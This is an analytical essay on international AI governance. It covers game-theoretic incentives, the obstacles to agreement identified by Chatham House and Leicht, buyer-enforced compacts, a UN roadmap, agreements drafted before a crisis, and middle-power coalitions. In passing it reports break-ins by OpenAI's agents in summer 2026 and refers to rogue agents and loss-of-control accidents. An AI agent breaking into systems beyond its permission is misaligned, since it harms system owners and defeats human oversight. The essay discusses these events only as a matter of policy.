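Most importantly, the parties disagree about the risk, and therefore about which game they are playing. Suppose a government comes to believe that racing ahead alone might destroy its own society as well as its rival's, and so lowers its payoff for cheating from 4 to 2.5. It would then prefer to keep the limit as long as its rival does, which turns its prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But if the rival still values cheating at 4, the agreement needs checks on compliance. Evidence that changes governments' minds about the risk of losing control of AI can therefore help sustain a limit as much as a better inspection method can.

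Players in a prisoner's dilemma often cooperate if they expect to meet again, because each can punish the other's cheating in the next round. The threat of punishment works badly if a government thinks the first country to build a superhuman system will win permanently, because there would then be no next round.

### Why governments have not agreed

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, attributes the gaps partly to that belief in a decisive prize. It argues that the political economy of AI makes binding coordination close to impossible at present, and that better summits or clearer principles won't change this. The United States and China both put national advantage first. Institutions such as the UN cannot enforce anything against them, and often have to settle for wording every member will accept.

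Companies also have far more money and information than the governments that would supervise them. The paper cites a December 2025 estimate that the largest cloud companies would make capital investments of $527 billion in 2026. At that rate, they would spend the initial two-year budget of Britain's safety institute, £100 million, in a little over two hours. The comparison exaggerates the problem, since a regulator doesn't have to build data centres, but regulators compete with these companies for engineers.

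The last barrier the paper lists is a lack of shared facts. Governments can't agree on whether someone has broken a rule if they dispute what a model can do, and the companies hold most of the evidence.

Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that no major AI power has an incentive to offer terms the others could accept, whereas many advocates assume that experts could design an arrangement to satisfy everyone. The United States can already regulate its own companies, and it mostly wants things from allies that are unrelated to AI safety, such as manufacturing, military bases and intelligence. A Chinese proposal would fail because any country that joined would risk losing access to American chips and models.

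He adds that governments change their minds about AI faster than diplomats can negotiate. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about product safety. When AI became politically important, heads of government took over from the officials and reopened the compromises those officials had made, and the law nearly failed. A treaty that took five years to negotiate could go through several such reversals.

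Events in 2026 support part of this account. The Trump administration did offer terms for the incident channel that Beijing could accept, but the channel restricts neither side's AI development. Wilkinson and colleagues allow for such limited cooperation, and Leicht's argument remains convincing for limits on training. His evidence that foreign ministries barely notice AI is now less persuasive. He cites the weak response of India and the EU to an American rule of January 2025 that sorted countries into tiers for access to chips, but European politicians reacted much more strongly in June 2026, when Washington cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models.

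For many developing countries, the most pressing problem is getting access to AI at all. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites figures from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, while more than 150 countries have no such centres. The paper also reports that 118 countries take no part in existing international initiatives on AI governance.

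A government in that position has sensible reasons to put access first. If it refuses a model that hasn't passed safety tests, its schools and clinics lose a benefit now, while the worldwide risk hardly changes. Yet a country with few hospitals would probably suffer more than most from a pandemic. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, richer countries pay into a fund that helps poorer ones replace banned chemicals. A safety agreement could similarly offer computing power, training or early access to defensive tools in return for accepting common safety conditions.

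### A compact that buyers enforce

The Strategic Foresight Group would leave most AI regulation to individual countries and concentrate on extreme risks. Founding Fuel lists the five parts of its proposed compact:

- an accord that defines unacceptable systems, such as those that help someone develop weapons of mass destruction;
- a protocol with common standards for identifying and managing extreme risks;
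- an exchange for reports of incidents, near misses and newly discovered weaknesses;
- an international insurance facility, whose insurers would demand safety measures before covering a high-risk system;
- a "two-key" rule, under which the most dangerous scientific models would need approval from an independent body as well as from their developer.

Some of these parts would be much harder to set up than others. The exchange is structured mostly like the warning table, so a few willing countries could start it. The two-key rule is closer to the training table, because a country that doesn't require the second key lets its own developers release first. The insurance facility would be hard to price, because insurers set prices from past losses and extreme AI accidents have no such record. After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and cover became widely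 available again only after Congress promised to share the losses.

Strategic Foresight Group relies on importing countries, rather than a world regulator, to enforce the compact through the conditions they set. It calls this demand-side governance. These countries could require risk assessments and certificates, restrict what public bodies buy, or make power grid operators carry insurance. For instance, a Brazilian hospital group might be allowed to buy only from developers that had passed an agreed biological test and promised to report incidents within 72 hours.

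The buyers' main leverage is the size of their markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an article in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release tests and independent audits. These economies together produced roughly $32 trillion in 2024, nearly 30% of world output and somewhat more than the United States. Output is only a rough guide to their AI spending, but few companies could easily give up a market that large.

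According to ICT4Peace, speakers at the launch of the Strategic Foresight Group's report also named minerals as a source of leverage. That leverage is more doubtful, because much of the world's refining takes place in China and a mining country that withheld its exports would immediately lose income.

The EU's experience is the best evidence against the idea. The EU has often set standards for the world because companies found it cheaper to follow its rules everywhere than to make two versions of a product. Wilkinson and colleagues find that this "Brussels Effect" has not yet appeared in AI. Many countries that might have copied the EU have instead turned away from strict regulation or sought deals with the US or China. A group of buyers could break up in the same way, because each member would be tempted to drop its conditions in exchange for an earlier release or a new data centre.

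Supporters can reply that buyers don't need other governments to copy their laws if the developers comply. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice. A short list of conditions about weapons and incidents would be easier to meet than the whole AI Act, and harder for a company to reject in public. Buyers could also require developers to report break-ins by their unreleased agents as a condition of selling finished models. They couldn't impose such conditions on the developers of open-weight models, but they could forbid banks and power companies to use an untested one. That would protect those companies' systems from the model's own failures, but not from an attacker who uses it elsewhere.

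### A roadmap through the United Nations

Camelli and de Mooij, who work at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, want the UN's Global Dialogue to produce a single framework with six annexes. The framework would rest on three aims: managing AI's risks, sharing its rewards and making national rules compatible. The annexes would cover:

1. common tests for frontier models
2. reliable public information
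3. access to computing power, data and skills
4. governments' own use of AI
5. compatible regulations, including templates for mutual recognition
6. the division of work between international bodies

The work would take 24 months. In the first six, governments would consult and agree on the outline. Over the next year, they would hold discussions based on technical papers from the UN's scientific panel. In the last six months, they would turn the results into a negotiated text for the General Assembly.

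The plan's leverage comes from the UN's near-universal membership, which gives those 118 countries a seat and lets governments trade support for different annexes. A government that cares mainly about the third annex might support the first to secure the third. Camelli and de Mooij argue that cooperation on climate change, migration and pandemics advanced only after governments gathered scattered initiatives into one framework.

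But governments do not negotiate at the Dialogue, by design. It meets for two days a year, and the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget. Camelli and de Mooij acknowledge both limits, yet their plan needs a negotiation and a secretariat. The broad agenda also makes it harder to address extreme risks, because only the first annex deals directly with dangerous models, and governments could spend most of the two years arguing about elections and data centres.

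The Dialogue could leave the negotiating to the General Assembly, where the United States has no veto. The Assembly approved the scientific panel's members over American opposition and could probably adopt a roadmap the same way. But its resolutions don't bind anyone to regulate a company, and American developers could ignore the roadmap. It seems more useful for giving poorer countries testing capacity and a voice than for restraining the leading developers. Its templates for mutual recognition could help importers who wanted to rely on one another's findings.

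### Agreements drafted before a crisis

If governments can't agree now, they may agree after a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues accept this as a second-best strategy and want governments to prepare for it by drafting agreements in advance. Negotiators would settle the scope, the main duties, the technical terms and how to check compliance. They would write the rest as separate modules, so that ministers could adopt the module on biological weapons, for example, without the one on finance. Agreed "red lines" would determine when a module came into use.

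Drafting agreements early has worked before. American officials had a complete draft for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before governments were ready to adopt it. When the politics changed, the draft helped them agree fairly quickly in Kigali in 2016. Leicht recommends a similar approach for AI. He expects leaders to settle agreements in late-night crisis meetings, and wants short proposals "in the drawer" that they can use without reading a treatise.

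Wilkinson and colleagues examine three earlier crises to see when a shock leads to lasting rules. The table summarises their evidence.

| | Financial crisis, 2007–08 | WannaCry computer attack, 2017 | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Over $2 trillion in asset value | About $8 billion worldwide; £92 million for Britain's health service | Over 7 million recorded deaths; an estimated 19 to 36 million excess deaths |
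| Did it hit the major powers alike? | Yes | It spread widely but at random | Yes, but they blamed one another |
| Did they agree on the cause? | Largely | Yes: a known software flaw | No |
| Was an institution ready? | Yes: central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | In Britain, but not internationally | The WHO, without powers of enforcement |
| International result | The Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules for banks | Clearer norms about attacks on hospitals, but few new rules | A pandemic agreement with few firm duties |

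Only the financial crisis produced strong international rules, and the crisis with by far the most deaths produced very little. The size of a disaster is therefore a poor guide to whether governments will cooperate afterwards. Agreement on the cause and an institution ready to act seem to matter more, though three cases that the researchers chose for their variety can't establish that.

This result is especially discouraging for extreme risks. If someone used a model to start an epidemic, the aftermath would probably resemble that of Covid-19, with a disputed origin and governments accusing each other. After a loss-of-control accident, attention would turn to one company and its home country. A banking failure caused by AI would come closest to the conditions of 2008, but the resulting rules might cover trading software but not pathogens.

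The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 are a small test of the theory. They did little damage, affected only a few countries, and fell under no international body's authority. By the Chatham House criteria, they should have led to little international regulation, and so far they have. Washington and Beijing announced a channel, American companies signed a voluntary accord, and other governments asked for more.

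The channel from the September talks still lacks a definition of an incident, and the Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) compares it to a telephone that nobody knows when to pick up. If officials had already drafted a two-page definition with a reporting deadline, the presidents might have adopted that too.

The most serious objection is that the first real crisis could be the catastrophe. A promise to act after a disaster also gives governments an excuse to do nothing before one. Wilkinson and colleagues don't claim that crises are desirable, and drafting takes so few resources that it needn't displace prevention. A near miss might also be enough to prompt governments to use the drafts. These points justify preparing for a crisis, but only alongside other routes.

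Agreements made in haste can also be bad or short-lived. Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles, whose negotiators ignored expert advice because voters wanted to punish Germany. He prefers the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a model, since it dealt with one danger from one country and had the support of both China and Russia. But the United States left it in 2018. After the financial crisis, poorer countries had little influence on rules that affected them. Drafting early would help here too, because governments with small delegations could take part before the emergency began.

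### Coalitions of middle powers

Middle powers, countries with substantial wealth or influence that cannot match the United States or China in AI, have called for more coordination. In September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the EU launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. According to The Tribune, they wanted companies to publish safety protocols backed by compulsory tests and outside review, and governments to report serious incidents to one another. They also asked the UN to consider a body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when a model crossed a capability threshold. PYMNTS reports that more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call by late October. Neither the United States nor China signed.

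Norway and Finland led the initiative, and Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were among the first to join. Britain did not join, although it has one of the strongest safety institutes. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that Prime Minister Andy Burnham nevertheless promised the UN General Assembly that Britain would lead efforts towards a global agreement on AI. Britain will have some control over the G20 agenda when it takes over the presidency in 2027.

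Middle powers can bargain with more than access to their markets. The Netherlands and South Korea dominate some steps in chip production, Switzerland and Qatar can host talks between rivals, and India's vote carries weight in the UN. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that such countries can together preserve some real choice in technology, though none could do so alone.

Gideon Rachman is sceptical of the middle powers project. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), he writes that smaller countries already depend dangerously on the great powers, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Recent events support him, including Washington's June order against Anthropic. At least three countries that signed the September call (Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) also signed the American-led San Francisco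 Declaration in November, because they want secure supplies of chips. The Netherlands would find it very hard to withhold lithography machines from American suppliers while it relied on American protection in NATO. Leicht adds that the great powers may see a safety proposal from middle powers as a trick to catch up.

If the coalition tried to force the United States to limit training, the dependence Rachman describes would probably defeat it. But its members need no one's permission to warn one another about rogue agents, share testing laboratories and agree on common conditions for public purchases. They could answer Leicht's suspicion by applying the same conditions to their own developers, such as Mistral in France. His claim that middle powers have no technical edge is too strong, since Britain's AISI finds weaknesses that American companies want to know about.

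So far the coalition has issued only a statement. In *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response, Aguirre (2026) welcomes the leaders' call but asks for practical solutions. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to agree on a safety agenda and red lines before the Geneva summit in June 2027. Incident reporting would be a sensible place to start, because each member would benefit even if the United States and China stayed out. Australia is preparing AI safety legislation and Britain is considering mandatory incident reporting, so both could have a reporting law before any treaty takes effect.
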